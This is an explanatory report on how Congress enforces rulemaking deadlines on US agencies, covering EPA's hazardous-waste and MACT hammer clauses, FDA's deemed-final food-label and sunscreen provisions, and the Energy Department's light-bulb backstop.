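The worst figures come from Yeatman (2013), *EPA's Woeful Deadline Performance Raises Questions about Agency Competence, Climate Change Regulations*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute. Yeatman compared statutory and actual dates in three core Clean Air Act programs and found that 196 of the 200 rules issued since 1993 were late, by an average of 2,072 days, or more than five and a half years. Another 212 duties were still overdue in July 2013. The institute is critical of EPA, but the study lists the dates, so readers can check them.

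Yeatman's sample is weak evidence about agencies in general, because Congress had given EPA a very ambitious schedule for toxic air pollutants. Limits for every listed industry were due by November 2000, and one missed date could make the next review late. Yeatman treats EPA's record as evidence of incompetence and criticizes the agency for choosing to take on climate rules. He also says that EPA has limited resources relative to its duties, which would explain much of the delay even if EPA were competent.

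The Clean Air Act requires EPA to review its outdoor air-quality standards every five years and revise them if necessary. Yeatman's study lists 12 late reviews of six pollutants, and the typical one was more than seven years overdue. Only one review with a deadline, for ozone in 1997, finished on time. The longest delay was for lead, whose review was due in 1983. EPA finished it in 2008 under a court order and cut the limit from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic meter.

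An agency can finish a review on time and keep the existing limit, and it can change a limit without waiting for the next deadline. In 2020 EPA kept its annual limit for fine soot at 12 micrograms per cubic meter. After a change of president, it began a new review in 2021, ahead of schedule, and adopted a limit of 9 in 2024. The D.C. Circuit upheld that rule in June 2026 (King 2026, *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*). By then EPA had missed another deadline, in February, for naming the areas that fail the new standard, so the limit was law but EPA had not yet identified where it required cleaner air.

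The roughly 100 days that Gersen and O'Connell attribute to deadlines is a small gain compared with overruns of a year or more, and they described the effect as relatively modest for many agencies. It may also partly reflect the kinds of rules that receive deadlines, since Congress tends to set them for matters it considers urgent. They also found that when people do sue, those who can point to a missed date are more likely to get past the early stages of the lawsuit and to win.

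## What happened when EPA faced hammer clauses?

Under the 1984 hazardous-waste law, EPA met nearly every early deadline that carried a hammer clause but missed most of the law's other deadlines. Under the Clean Air Act, it did not finish standards for more than 25 industries on time, and then wrote a rule that postponed most of the consequences.

### How a hammer clause changes the value of delay

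Suppose a company pays nothing under current law, would pay $1 million a year under the rule an agency is writing, and would pay $5 million a year under the hammer clause. If the statute doesn't address missed deadlines, or if a default-continuation clause keeps the old threshold in force, each year of delay saves the company $1 million, so it has reason to ask for more studies and a longer comment period. With a hammer clause, each year of delay past the deadline costs the company $4 million more than the rule would have. The company then wants the agency to finish, and may even lobby for the agency to get the staff it needs.

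The company will also accept a stricter rule than before, since any rule that costs it less than $5 million a year is better than the hammer. Groups that want strict limits have less need to sue over lateness and may be content to let the hammer take effect. If the agency misses the deadline, it now faces angry companies on a known date instead of a lawsuit some years later.

The influence of a hammer clause depends on people believing it will take effect. A company that doubts this can lobby Congress to move the date, or the agency to read the clause narrowly, instead of trying to shape the rule itself. Very harsh hammers are the easiest to doubt because officials also fear the disruption. A hammer that closely resembles the expected rule is believable but gives people little reason to hurry. Congress has tried hammers of various strengths, first for EPA's hazardous waste rules and later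 for food labels and light bulbs.

### The land-disposal bans of 1984

In 1976 Congress gave EPA 18 months to write rules for hazardous waste. EPA issued them between 1980 and 1983, some under court order. By then senior EPA officials were caught up in a scandal over alleged favoritism in the waste programs, and Congress had stopped trusting the agency to set its own schedule. GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1988) counted 76 deadlines in the November 1984 amendments, eight of them with hammers. Porter (1986), then head of EPA's waste office, counted 72 and described the hammers as typically "more draconian" than EPA's normal requirements.

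The most important hammers concerned land disposal, which includes landfills, waste ponds and deep wells. Congress banned the land disposal of untreated hazardous waste in stages and let EPA create an exception to each ban by setting a treatment standard. A standard could be a maximum concentration of a chemical or a required treatment method, such as incineration. Waste that met the standard could still go into a properly lined landfill.

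*An Overview of RCRA* (Hill 1991), an EPA lawyer's guide to the hazardous-waste law, explains that if EPA set no standard for a waste, the hammer barred companies from burying it, even after cleaning it to a level that EPA might have accepted. The main exception was for a company that could show, with reasonable certainty, that nothing hazardous would escape from the site for as long as the waste stayed dangerous.

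Congress could write the thresholds for one group of wastes into the hammer itself because California's regulators had already worked them out. The group became known as the California list. It included, for example, liquid wastes with at least 1,000 milligrams per liter of cyanide, 500 of lead or 20 of mercury, and acids with a pH of 2 or below. From July 1987, the ban applied to wastes that met these thresholds. EPA could replace the thresholds with stricter ones where health required it.

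No such list existed for the several hundred other wastes that EPA had classed as hazardous. Congress told EPA to rank them by danger, divide them into three parts and set standards for one part at a time. The first two deadlines carried only "soft" hammers. If EPA missed one, companies could keep burying the waste, but only in a landfill or pond that met the design requirements for new sites, such as double liners. The waste's producer also had to certify that it had looked for treatment and that burial was its only practical choice. A full ban on burying any waste that still lacked a standard would take effect on 8 May 1990.

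| Deadline | Wastes | If EPA set no standard | What EPA did |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1986 | Certain solvents and dioxins | Ban | Issued standards on time |
| July 1987 | California list | Ban above Congress's concentrations | Issued its rule on time |
| August 1988 | First third of the remaining wastes | Soft hammer | Set standards for some and left others to the soft hammer |
| June 1989 | Second third | Soft hammer | Set standards for some and left others to the soft hammer |
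| May 1990 | Last third, plus any waste still without a standard | Ban | Issued the last rule on the day |

GAO found in April 1988 that EPA had completed the work for three of the four hammer deadlines that had passed, but for only 24 of the 62 ordinary ones. The fourth hammer deadline covered 150 petitions from companies asking EPA to take their waste off the hazardous list. EPA decided 147 of them by the deadline in November 1986, and the hammer then ended the temporary exemptions for the other three.

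Four deadlines are a small sample, and EPA might have put the same tasks first without any hammers. Treatment standards allow a closer comparison, because the same office did the same kind of work with and without hammers. Whenever EPA added a new waste to its hazardous list, the law gave it six months to set a treatment standard, with no hammer. Hill reports that EPA issued all the standards backed by hammers on time, but in 1991 was still working on standards for several newly listed wastes.

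Hill's claim that EPA was punctual needs qualifying, because EPA only partly met the soft deadlines. According to EPA's press release of 8 May 1990 (EPA 1990), the last rule affected 349 listed wastes. EPA's lists held somewhat fewer than 400 at the time. Some of the 349 may already have had a standard that the rule only adjusted, but EPA clearly left much of the work to the final day of a schedule that Congress had divided into thirds. The soft hammers caused companies some paperwork and expense, whereas the full ban would have left many of them with nowhere legal to put their waste.

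EPA finished that day partly because the law let it postpone the effects of the rule, which it estimated would cost $350 million to $440 million a year. Companies had until August 1990 to comply if treatment plants had room for their waste. If not, the law allowed extensions of up to two years, and EPA gave them until May 1992. Without the extensions, EPA would have had to choose between issuing a rule that many companies could not obey and missing its deadline, which would have been worse for them.

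EPA's method also helped. The agency based its standards on what the best available treatment could achieve. In 1989 a federal appeals court accepted this approach but wanted a fuller explanation, and in February 1990 EPA explained that it could not calculate the concentration at which a waste stopped being a threat. Engineers can measure what an incinerator leaves behind much faster than scientists can agree on a safe dose, the question that delayed the arsenic limit for more than a decade. A hammer clause for a health-based threshold might have led to a late or poor rule.

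### What the hammers cost EPA's other work

EPA moved staff from work without deadlines to work with them. The director of its waste office told GAO that she could not meet every deadline with the resources she had. She suspended work on adding several chemicals to the hazardous list, including the weedkillers linuron and bromacil, because she thought it would take a lot of effort for little result. EPA also missed ordinary deadlines for controlling air pollution from waste sites and for deciding whether used oil was hazardous.

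Cleanup had no deadline. EPA estimated that about 2,500 of the country's 5,000 hazardous-waste facilities might be leaking and that cleaning them up could take until 2025. It thought about 800 might end up in Superfund, the federal cleanup program, possibly at public expense. GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1990) found that EPA had still not assessed most facilities for leaks and was proceeding with remedies at only 95.

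The 1984 law created some of the work that EPA neglected. It required landfills and other land-disposal sites to certify that they were monitoring groundwater and could pay for future damage, or stop taking waste. By January 1988, 956 of 1,451 sites had failed to certify and had to close. EPA was supposed to ensure that they closed safely while their owners could still be made to pay, but it fell behind because it had a statutory deadline for permitting the remaining sites and none for closures.

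EPA official Nancy Firestone made a similar complaint about waste prevention in a panel discussion, *Regulating Solid and Hazardous Wastes* (Firestone, Ahrens and colleagues, 1992). She said that the states and EPA's regional offices thought prevention should be the first priority, but that it lost out in the federal budget because it had neither a hammer nor a deadline. She also said that hazardous-waste rules had moved through EPA faster than any others.

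It is hard to know how much of this neglect hammers caused, since 68 of the 76 deadlines had none. The acting director who took over the waste office in 1988 agreed that tasks without dates got less attention, but said some were slow because they were complicated and involved the public heavily. GAO concluded that Congress would do better to agree on measurable goals with EPA than to add more deadlines. That approach depends on Congress trusting the agency, which it did not in 1984.

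### Section 112(j) of the Clean Air Act

In 1990 Congress tried a different kind of hammer clause. It told EPA to set limits on toxic air pollution for every industry with large emitters, meaning plants that could release at least 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons of several. EPA had to base each limit on maximum achievable control technology (MACT), which reflects what the cleanest plants in the industry already achieve. The last limits were due on 15 November 2000.

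If EPA was more than 18 months late with a standard, section 112(j), which lawyers called the "MACT hammer", required each plant in the industry to apply for its own limit. The state agency that issued the plant's permit then had to set a limit equivalent to the one EPA should have written. States had 18 months to act on a complete application, and existing plants could then have up to three years to comply.

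In theory, a plant would face about the same limit from a state as under a national standard. The hammer's pressure came from the application process. Plants would have to prepare expensive applications without knowing what limit they would get, and states would have to do the analysis that EPA had failed to do, thousands of times over. EPA would feel the effect mainly through complaints. The 1984 ban, by contrast, would have taken effect without any applications.

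EPA missed the 2000 deadline for more than 25 categories of industry, according to Friedland and Savage's law firm note, *EPA Revises the Requirements of the "MACT Hammer"* (2002). projectfinance.law's *New Air Toxics Rules for Power Plants* (2002) put the number at more than 60 categories and subcategories, and Earthjustice's *EPA Violates Clean Air Act* put it at more than 80. The count depends largely on whether one counts industries or rules, since a single late rule on organic chemicals covered 23 categories. Applications were due on 15 May 2002.

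Six weeks before that date, EPA split the application in two. Part 1, still due on 15 May, required little more than a plant's name, address, industry and types of equipment. Part 2, due 24 months later, required the emissions data and other details a state would need to set a limit. EPA had already extended the application dates for two earlier groups of late standards, but only briefly, because those standards were nearly finished.

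EPA explained its two-part application process in *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants for Source Categories* (2002). Section 112(j) required applications "beginning 18 months after" the missed deadline, and EPA argued that "beginning" allowed a process in stages. It had first proposed a six-month gap between the two parts. Commenters objected that more than 80,000 sources would prepare applications that would become useless once EPA issued its standards. EPA agreed and chose 24 months, the time it expected to need to finish the standards, though it conceded that gathering the information was unlikely to take that long.

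The length of the extension therefore depended on how late EPA expected to be. On the original schedule, the last existing plants would have had to meet state limits by about November 2006. EPA's rule would have moved that deadline to about November 2008, if any state had needed to set a limit.

### The fight over the extension

The environmental law group Earthjustice accused EPA of breaking the Clean Air Act. It argued that Congress had written the hammer because EPA habitually ignored its deadlines, and that the extension would save polluters money while people breathed chemicals such as dioxins and mercury for longer. Earthjustice represented the Sierra Club, which sued on 25 April 2002, arguing that the statute did not allow EPA to add any time to the 18 months. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *MACT Hammer Update*, industry groups asked the court to dismiss the suit because the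 Sierra Club had not objected during the comment period. But the proposal then open for comment contained a gap of only six months.

EPA settled before the court ruled. Under the first version of the agreement, announced in August 2002, Part 2 applications would be due in May 2003, after 12 months instead of 24. EPA received 110 comments, and most opposed some part of the deal. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2002), which represents small businesses within the federal government, told EPA that each application could cost $10,000 to $50,000 or more. At those rates, applications for 80,000 facilities would cost $800 million to $4 billion. The Office warned that many applicants were small firms without the expertise to complete the forms, and that state agencies short of money could not handle so many applications. It also argued that the money would be wasted, because EPA would probably publish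 its own standards before the states finished.

The cost estimate was probably too high. The 80,000 figure began as EPA's count of "affected sources", and under its rules a single machine could count as one, so a plant might have several. Earthjustice wrote that "hundreds" of major sources still lacked limits. The objection about waste was stronger, and EPA accepted it.

EPA had wanted state agencies to notify every plant covered by the hammer within 120 days, but it dropped the requirement after some replied that they did not have up-to-date lists of those plants. A plant that was unsure whether section 112(j) covered it could ask its state for a ruling, which delayed its detailed application. EPA believed that hundreds of these requests were pending by 2003, and that many companies had filed them only to gain time.

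The solution came from organizations of state and local governments. In the final settlement of 26 November 2002, EPA and the Sierra Club gave each industry its own deadline for the detailed application. For most industries, this was 60 days after EPA was scheduled to issue the standard, so plants would have to apply only if EPA was late, and then almost immediately. *Section 112(j) "MACT Hammer"*, which Pennsylvania's Department of Environmental Protection prepared for companies, lists the dates.

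| Detailed application due | Industries included |
|---|---|
| 15 May 2003 | Coke ovens, semiconductor manufacturing, brick making |
| 30 October 2003 | Combustion turbines, iron foundries, lime manufacturing |
| 28 April 2004 | Most industrial boilers, plywood, car painting |
| 13 August 2005 | Boilers that burn hazardous waste |

EPA signed the last 13 standards in the first group on 28 February 2003, according to West Virginia DEP (2003), the state's environmental agency. That was about two weeks before 16 March, the deadline for completing them before the applications became necessary. One would expect this timing from an agency facing a credible hammer, but EPA and the Sierra Club had also negotiated a schedule for the standards and submitted it to a court as a consent decree. EPA had already proposed all 13, some of them in 2001. The hammer may have mattered less than the decree, or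 may have come when the work was almost done.

In *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants for Source Categories* (2003), the rule that put the settlement into effect, EPA wrote that the "prompt and significant consequences" of missing one of the staggered dates would create new incentives for EPA and others. Its 2002 rule had removed almost all such consequences for two years. A drafter who wants a hammer clause to work should put the date and the required action in the statute, because an agency that writes the rules for its own hammer clause can weaken it.

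### How many case-by-case limits did states set?

Nobody seems to have published a count of the limits states set. The number was probably very small during the dispute, because states could not set limits without the detailed applications, and EPA expected to finish every standard before any of those applications were due, according to its 2003 fact sheet *Final Amendments to the "General Provisions" of National Emission Standards*.

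The clause became important again when courts struck down some of the finished standards. The environmental consultancy ALL4 lists four, one for polyvinyl chloride production, struck down in 2005, and three for brick making, clay ceramics and industrial boilers, struck down in 2007. EPA had missed no new deadline, but plants in these industries again had no national limit. At least one state, North Carolina, wrote case-by-case limits for boilers into plants' permits.

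Other states had less guidance. EPA did not propose rules on what states should do after a court voids a standard until March 2010, in its *Proposed Amendments Outlining Requirements for States to Set Case-by-Case Emission Standards* (2010). That June, it proposed a new national standard for boilers, nearly ten years after the original deadline.

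## What happened when late FDA rules became final by law?

A deemed-final clause makes an existing text binding, so the drafter has to choose which text. In 1990, Congress chose FDA's latest proposals on food labels, which were legally final for about two months before FDA replaced them. In 2020, it chose a sunscreen standard that FDA had issued in 1999 but never let take effect. That standard is still the basis of US sunscreen law.

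### The food-label clause

Congress had reasons to doubt that FDA would finish food-label rules on its own. At a House hearing in November 1989, members asked the White House budget office about an FDA draft rule on health claims that had never come out. Pink Sheet's *OMB "Stands Ready to Review" FDA Food Labeling Policy Regs* reported that an official replied that the office gave advice and did not "kill" regulations. State officials quoted by the National Academies also blamed FDA for not enforcing its existing rules.

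The *Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990* gave FDA 12 months to propose rules and 24 months, until 8 November 1992, to finish them. If FDA missed the second deadline, the Act provided that the proposed rules "shall be considered as the final regulations", and FDA would only have to publish a notice of their new status.

Many of the rules set technical thresholds. FDA had to define "free", "low", "light" (or "lite"), "reduced", "less" and "high", unless it found a term misleading. A company could describe the level of a nutrient only in terms that FDA had defined. Under FDA's eventual definition, for example, a "low fat" food has no more than 3 grams of fat in a customary serving.

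FDA also had to set standards for serving sizes, based on the amount people customarily eat. Most of the other numbers depended on these standards. If a company could halve the stated serving of a snack with 5 grams of fat per serving, it could list 2.5 grams and sell the snack as "low fat".

The Act's new duties were to begin six months after FDA issued final rules, or six months after the proposals became final by law. The clause that made the proposals final therefore also ensured that the duties would begin by 8 May 1993, however late FDA was. The 2004 order to define "gluten-free" had no such clause, and FDA finished that definition five years late.

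### November 1992

FDA published its main proposals on 27 November 1991, 19 days after the 12-month limit. In February 1992, food processors asked for an extra year to change their labels, and parts of the industry complained that the proposed definitions would eliminate products such as "light" ice cream and "low fat" cereals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1992). Over the year FDA reviewed more than 40,000 comments and held three public hearings.

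The final obstacle was a dispute between FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which regulates meat. FDA wanted each label to show the amount of fat and other nutrients as a percentage of what a person needs in a day. The department said this would confuse people because their needs differ. Consumer groups and members of Congress accused it of protecting the meat industry. The Act did not cover meat, but the department had agreed to follow the same format so that shoppers would not face two kinds of label. This gave it a say in rules that Congress had assigned to FDA.

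The deadline fell on a Sunday. On Monday 9 November, officials again failed to agree, and the administration let the year-old proposals become final without the changes that health officials and food companies had recommended, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Food Label Rules Take Effect as Dietary Fat Dispute Is Unsettled*. FDA confirmed in a notice on 27 November that the proposals had become final.

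President Bush had lost the election days before the deadline, so little time remained to change the rules. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush to Seek to End Feud Over Food Labeling Rules*, he called the two department heads to the White House for a meeting on 30 November. Two days later, the health department announced an agreement in *Labeling for Processed Foods* (1992). FDA and the Department of Agriculture would use the same label, which would relate a food's contents to an average daily calorie intake, much as FDA had wanted.

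FDA published its final rules on 6 January 1993, two weeks before the new president took office. On the same day it revoked the rules that had become final in November.

### How FDA replaced the November rules

Repealing a rule normally takes a new round of notice and comment, which FDA expected to last at least several months and skipped. FDA's *Food Labeling Regulations Implementing the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990* (1993) argued that the clause had not ended the rulemakings already under way, and that nothing in the congressional record suggested Congress wanted FDA to ignore the comments it had received. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly ten years later in *Peabody Coal*, when it refused to read a default as an order to give up a better result.

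FDA claimed "good cause" for the shortcut, partly because the public had already commented on the rules that were replacing the November ones. Another round of comment would also have left companies unsure which rules to follow, and some might have printed labels to meet the November rules and then had to reprint them.

FDA considered leaving the November rules in place, but it thought the new ones were much better. It also decided against calling the new rules "interim" because companies might then have waited to change their labels. As a precaution, it accepted comments for 30 days, but only on technical points that nobody had raised before.

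Nobody had to obey the November rules during the 59 days they were final, because their requirements did not apply until May 1993. This delay made the rules easy to replace. Without it, companies would have had to follow definitions that FDA had already decided to change.

Even so, the missed deadline had a lasting effect because it set the start date. FDA could not move the date for health claims, such as a claim that calcium helps prevent osteoporosis. For the other label rules, the Act allowed a delay of up to a year for "undue economic hardship". FDA's *Food Labeling* (1993) estimated that compliance by May 1993 would cost $1.5 billion, more than four times the estimate available when Congress passed the law. Companies would all have needed laboratory tests at once, driving up the price of testing. FDA delayed the other label rules by the full year, to May 1994.

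FDA wrote that the clause had "fully achieved its important purpose", though an agency that has just missed a deadline has reason to say so. FDA did finish more than 20 related rulemakings within two months of the deadline, which was fast by its usual standards. But it had begun work on label reform in August 1989, over a year before the Act.

### Magill's study of the clause

In *Congressional Control over Agency Rulemaking* (1995), legal scholar Magill examined how FDA wrote the food-label rules and whether the clause helped explain their speed. Magill concluded that the clause pressured FDA to settle the main issues and strengthened its position against food companies and other parts of the executive branch.

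A delay past November 1992 would make FDA's proposals binding, so anyone who wanted changes had to get them into the final rule before then. This gave food companies much the same reason to hurry as a hammer clause would, although the fallback was only FDA's own proposal.

The White House still had some control under the clause. The budget office also reviews proposals, so it could still influence the text that would become final. The president could also let the deadline pass, and he did so. But the Department of Agriculture's resistance delayed the label format by only two months and did not keep the daily percentages off the label.

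The gains came with drawbacks. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of Magill's findings, FDA neglected other duties, left some decisions to lower-level staff, and arguably had too little time to resolve certain scientific questions. GAO found similar problems at EPA's waste office. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, warned in 1993 that such clauses can produce "hastily imposed rules", especially when Congress sets a tight deadline and adds no staff or money.

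An agency that opposed a law could use the same clause to weaken it, by proposing a lax threshold and letting the deadline pass. FDA's experience gives little evidence about that risk, because the agency wanted to reform food labels in the case Magill studied.

Commentators disagree about whether the benefits of these clauses justify the drawbacks. *Statutory Hammers* argues that Congress should use strong defaults more often, because companies can now delay or defeat rules through lawsuits and need a reason to want the rules finished. Sylvester considers such clauses but prefers ordinary deadlines that courts enforce. Case law offers little help, since the few court decisions that mention these clauses do so only in passing.

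Congress soon used this kind of deadline again. Under the Dietary Supplement Act of 1992, FDA's June 1993 proposals for labeling vitamins and similar products would become final if the agency did not finish the rules by 31 December 1993. Two weeks before the deadline, an FDA official told a conference that the agency fully intended to publish on time, according to The Tan Sheet, a trade newsletter.

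### The sunscreen standard that never took effect

US law treats sunscreen as a drug. For most sunscreens, FDA sets a standard, called a monograph, that lists the permitted active ingredients (the filters that block ultraviolet light) and their maximum concentrations. A company may sell a product that meets the standard without separate approval.

FDA issued a final sunscreen standard in 1999 but suspended it before it took effect. Companies kept selling sunscreen under an enforcement policy that described the products FDA would not act against. In 2011 FDA issued a separate rule on sunscreen labels and effectiveness testing.

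The Sunscreen Innovation Act of 2014 created a faster review for new ingredients and told FDA to finish the main standard by November 2019. In February 2019 FDA proposed a standard that accepted only two of the 16 listed ingredients, zinc oxide and titanium dioxide, as safe and effective on the existing evidence. It asked for more data on most of the others, including how much the skin absorbs. Citeline's *CARES Act Makes Threatened Sunscreen Ingredients GRASE Again, But Next Steps Uncertain* describes the "monumental task" manufacturers faced in studying eight popular filters. FDA missed the November deadline.

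Four months later, Congress passed the CARES Act, best known for pandemic relief. The Act made the ingredient rules in the suspended 1999 standard binding from 27 March 2020, along with the 2011 rule on labels and testing. FDA's *Questions and Answers* calls the result the "deemed final order". The 1990 clause depended on FDA missing a future deadline, whereas Congress wrote this one after FDA had already missed one.

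If Congress had followed the 1990 model, the February 2019 proposal would have become binding. Most sunscreens on sale contained at least one filter that FDA had not accepted, so companies would have had to reformulate or withdraw them. Congress used the older text instead, which avoided this disruption but gave the legal status of generally recognized as safe and effective to filters whose safety data FDA had just called inadequate. FDA had not found these filters unsafe. Shoppers would have noticed little change when the older text took effect, because nearly the same terms had applied under the enforcement policy.

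The CARES Act also required FDA to propose a revised order by 27 September 2021. FDA met that deadline, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues First Orders and More Under the CARES Act* (2021). The proposal was substantively the same as the 2019 one, and Happi's *FDA's Final Order Won't Impact Sunscreens* explains that the old terms would stay in force until FDA issued a new final order. Congress set no deadline for the new final order. In June 2026 FDA was still amending the deemed order, so it had not yet replaced it.

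### New ingredients

The 1999 list also excluded newer filters. In the 2000s, manufacturers had asked FDA to accept eight that other countries allowed, including bemotrizinol, bisoctrizole and ecamsule. By 2015 FDA had replied that it needed more data on each. FDA (2026) added the first of the eight to the standard on 10 June 2026, allowing bemotrizinol at concentrations of up to 6%. It was the first new sunscreen ingredient in the standard since the late 1990s, according to *FDA Clears the Way for Bemotrizinol* (2026), a note by the law firm Venable.

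This wait was due more to FDA's requests for evidence than to the fallback. FDA had asked for more evidence long before 2020 and would probably have kept asking under any standard. The CARES Act made it easier to add an ingredient by letting FDA amend the standard by administrative order instead of a full rulemaking, and by letting companies request an order. The manufacturer DSM requested the addition of bemotrizinol in September 2024. FDA proposed the change in December 2025 and issued the final order six months later, less than 21 months after the request. Holland & Knight (2025), another law firm, welcomed the proposal as overdue after "decades of inaction" and noted that a government funding law had added further sunscreen reforms.

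A company can still sell a sunscreen filter from the 1999 list while questions about its absorption remain open, but a new filter stays off the market until its maker has answered those questions. Falling back on an old text tends to favor products that were on the market when it was written.

### A recent proposal or an old text

| | Food labels | Sunscreen |
|---|---|---|
| Text that became binding | FDA's proposals, mostly from November 1991 | Ingredient standard from 1999, with the 2011 rule on labels and testing |
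| Age of the main text at that point | About one year | About 21 years |
| Time as the binding text | 8 November 1992 to 6 January 1993 | Since 27 March 2020 |
| Effect on companies | Would have forced costly changes | Protected existing products |

A recent proposal is closer to current science than an old rule, but the agency wrote it before hearing the public's objections. The comments FDA received led to many changes, and any mistakes they exposed would have become law if the agency had stopped work in November 1992. A clause that makes a proposal final automatically is safer if people don't have to obey the rule until some months after it becomes final.

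The fallback also requires the agency to have published a proposal in time. The 1990 Act covered proposals "issued in accordance with" its 12-month requirement, and FDA's were 19 days late. FDA treated them as final anyway, but a company could have argued that they did not qualify. A drafter can prevent that argument by referring to the most recent proposal, whenever the agency issued it, and can add a second fallback in case the agency never issued one.

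When a statute falls back on an old text, that text is always available and rarely surprises anyone, but the companies it suits have no reason to help the agency replace it. Food companies in 1992 needed a final rule because they faced definitions they disliked and a bill of $1.5 billion. Sunscreen makers after 2020 had secure legal status for their existing filters, and the pending revision threatened to take that status away. The only pressure on FDA came from the deadline for a proposal, which it met. A statute that falls back on an old text therefore needs a deadline for the final replacement as well as for the proposal.

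## Do automatic fallbacks take effect as written?

The food-label clause of 1990 took effect on the date Congress set, and FDA confirmed it within three weeks. Congress wrote a comparable clause for light bulbs in 2007, but the Department of Energy denied that anything had triggered it, and the fallback standard took effect more than two and a half years late. Financial regulators twice postponed an automatic cut in the threshold for registering as a swap dealer and then cancelled it.

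### The light-bulb clause

A bulb's efficiency is the light it produces, in lumens, for each watt of power it uses. The incandescent and halogen bulbs on sale around 2020 produced fewer than 45 lumens per watt, while LED bulbs generally produced far more.

The Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007 required the Department of Energy to begin a rulemaking before 1 January 2014 on whether to change the standards for "general service lamps", the bulbs people use for everyday lighting, and whether to keep the exemptions for certain incandescent types. The department had to consider a minimum of 45 lumens per watt. If it decided to change the incandescent standards, it had to publish a final rule by 1 January 2017 and give manufacturers at least three years to comply.

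The fallback, known as the "backstop", applied if the department "fails to complete a rulemaking in accordance with clauses (i) through (iv)", which contained these instructions. It also applied if the final rule saved less energy than a minimum of 45 lumens per watt would. In either case, the Secretary of Energy "shall prohibit" sales of bulbs below that level from 1 January 2020.

This wording left a lot to argue about. Someone had to judge whether a rulemaking had followed four clauses of instructions, or compare the energy savings of two standards. The ban itself was written as an order to the Secretary, whose own department would have missed the deadline.

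Congress also made its own deadline harder to meet. From 2011 until May 2017, spending laws barred the department from using its funds to implement or enforce certain bulb standards, and the department concluded that it could not analyze incandescent bulbs. In March 2016 it wrote that its failure to do so would trigger the backstop automatically. On 19 January 2017, the day before a new president took office, it published two rules that widened the definition of a general service lamp to include many reflector bulbs, which people use in recessed ceiling lights, and decorative bulbs shaped like candles or globes. The wider definitions were to take effect on 1 January 2020, the same day as the backstop.

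### How the department found that nothing had happened

The National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA), which represents bulb makers, challenged the new definitions in court in March 2017 and settled with the department. In September 2019 the department withdrew the definitions and announced that the backstop had not applied.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2019) argues that the duty to publish a rule by 2017 arose "if, and only if" the Secretary had first decided that the incandescent standards needed changing. The Secretary had not yet decided, so in the department's view the deadline did not apply. The department argued that any other reading could lead to a ban on bulbs that the Secretary might later find needed no new standard. It also pointed out that other parts of the same law set unconditional dates. In December 2019 it completed the argument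 by deciding that stricter incandescent standards were not economically justified.

The wording gives this reading some support, since the 2017 date appears in a sentence that begins with a decision to amend. But the reading would let the department avoid the backstop forever by never making the first decision. Two California utilities also pointed out that Congress had allowed California and Nevada to adopt the 45-lumen standard from 2018, two years before the rest of the country, if the department had no final rule. That permission would have served no purpose if the department could take as long as it liked.

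NEMA also argued that the backstop was not "self-executing", so even if the conditions had occurred, nothing changed until the Secretary issued an order. The utilities replied that the department had treated an earlier backstop, for bulbs built to withstand rough use, as an administrative formality.

### Who was willing to decide

Fifteen states, New York City and the District of Columbia challenged the 2019 decision in the federal appeals court in New York that November, as did six environmental, consumer and tenant groups. The parties finished their written arguments, but the court had not heard the case by March 2021, when the case went on hold so that a new administration could reconsider the decision. The department changed its position before any appeals judge had ruled on whether the backstop applied.

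A California trial judge reached the question sooner. The California Energy Commission had applied the 45-lumen standard to bulbs made from 1 January 2018, according to a 2017 order in *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. California Energy Commission*, available on Justia. In November 2019 the commission extended the standard to the wider range of bulbs, starting on 1 January 2020. NEMA and another trade association sued in December and asked for an emergency order to block the extension.

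The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Denying Temporary Restraining Order* (2019), issued on December 31, concludes that California could act because the Department of Energy had not begun a rulemaking by January 2014 or adopted a final rule by January 2017. The six-page ruling was preliminary and bound nobody outside the case, but NEMA (2020) announced two weeks later that it had dropped the suit.

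Even the judge's short list included a disputable fact. The department maintained that it had begun the rulemaking on time because it had published a notice about its planned approach in December 2013. It is much easier for an agency to claim that it started a rulemaking, which it can do after quite modest steps, than to claim that it published a final rule.

### The 2022 reversal

After another change of president, the department reversed its position in May 2022. The Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2022) concluded that the backstop should have applied since 1 January 2020. The department had not finished its rulemaking by 2017. It had considered a 45-lumen minimum only for incandescent bulbs, not for all general service lamps, and it had never compared the energy savings as the statute required. The department added that even if Congress had allowed it to leave the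 standards alone, it had to make that choice by January 2017.

Because Congress had already chosen the number, the department did not have to show that the standard was economically justified. Free-market groups objected that this bypassed the law's protections for consumers.

The department timed the wider definitions to take effect before the ban, so that the ban would cover the added bulbs from its first day. The ban took effect on 25 July 2022, more than two years after the statutory start date. Retailers said they kept 6 to 12 months of incandescent stock, and the department acknowledged that its changes of position might have hurt both retailers and manufacturers. It therefore enforced the ban in stages. From August 2023, retailers could not sell bulbs below the standard, according to Inside Lighting's *DOE Seeks New Path for Future Light Bulb Standards* (2026).

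The delay was expensive, though estimates vary. California's energy commission and two consumer groups told the department that each month of delay cost consumers nearly $300 million in lost savings and added 800,000 tons of carbon emissions. Over the 43 months from January 2020 to August 2023, that would come to about $13 billion and 34 million tons. These commenters wanted quick enforcement. NEMA said supporters of the standard had overstated the savings because buyers were already switching to LEDs. Incandescent and halogen bulbs made up 33% of sales of ordinary pear-shaped bulbs in 2020, and the industry expected 23% by late 2021. Some states also enforced the standard during the delay.

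Green Building Advisor's *Energy Department Reverses Light Bulb Standards* reports a larger forecast from the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy, a research and advocacy group, that the 2020 standard would have saved 140 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, about the output of 45 large coal plants. The department reversed course in 2022, which recovered part of that saving, and the shift to LEDs would have produced some of it without any law.

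The 45-lumen standard has since remained in force through another change of president. In April 2024 the Department of Energy raised the minimum for the most common bulbs to more than 120 lumens per watt, effective July 2028, according to its *DOE Finalizes Efficiency Standards for Lightbulbs to Save Americans Billions*. President Trump ordered a rollback of lighting standards on 20 January 2025, but California Insider's *Trump Sought to Reverse Ban on Incandescent Light Bulbs* reports that the order has changed little and that experts think real change would need Congress. In July 2026 the department proposed new procedures for writing future standards. Inside Lighting says the proposal would leave the existing bulb rules in force.

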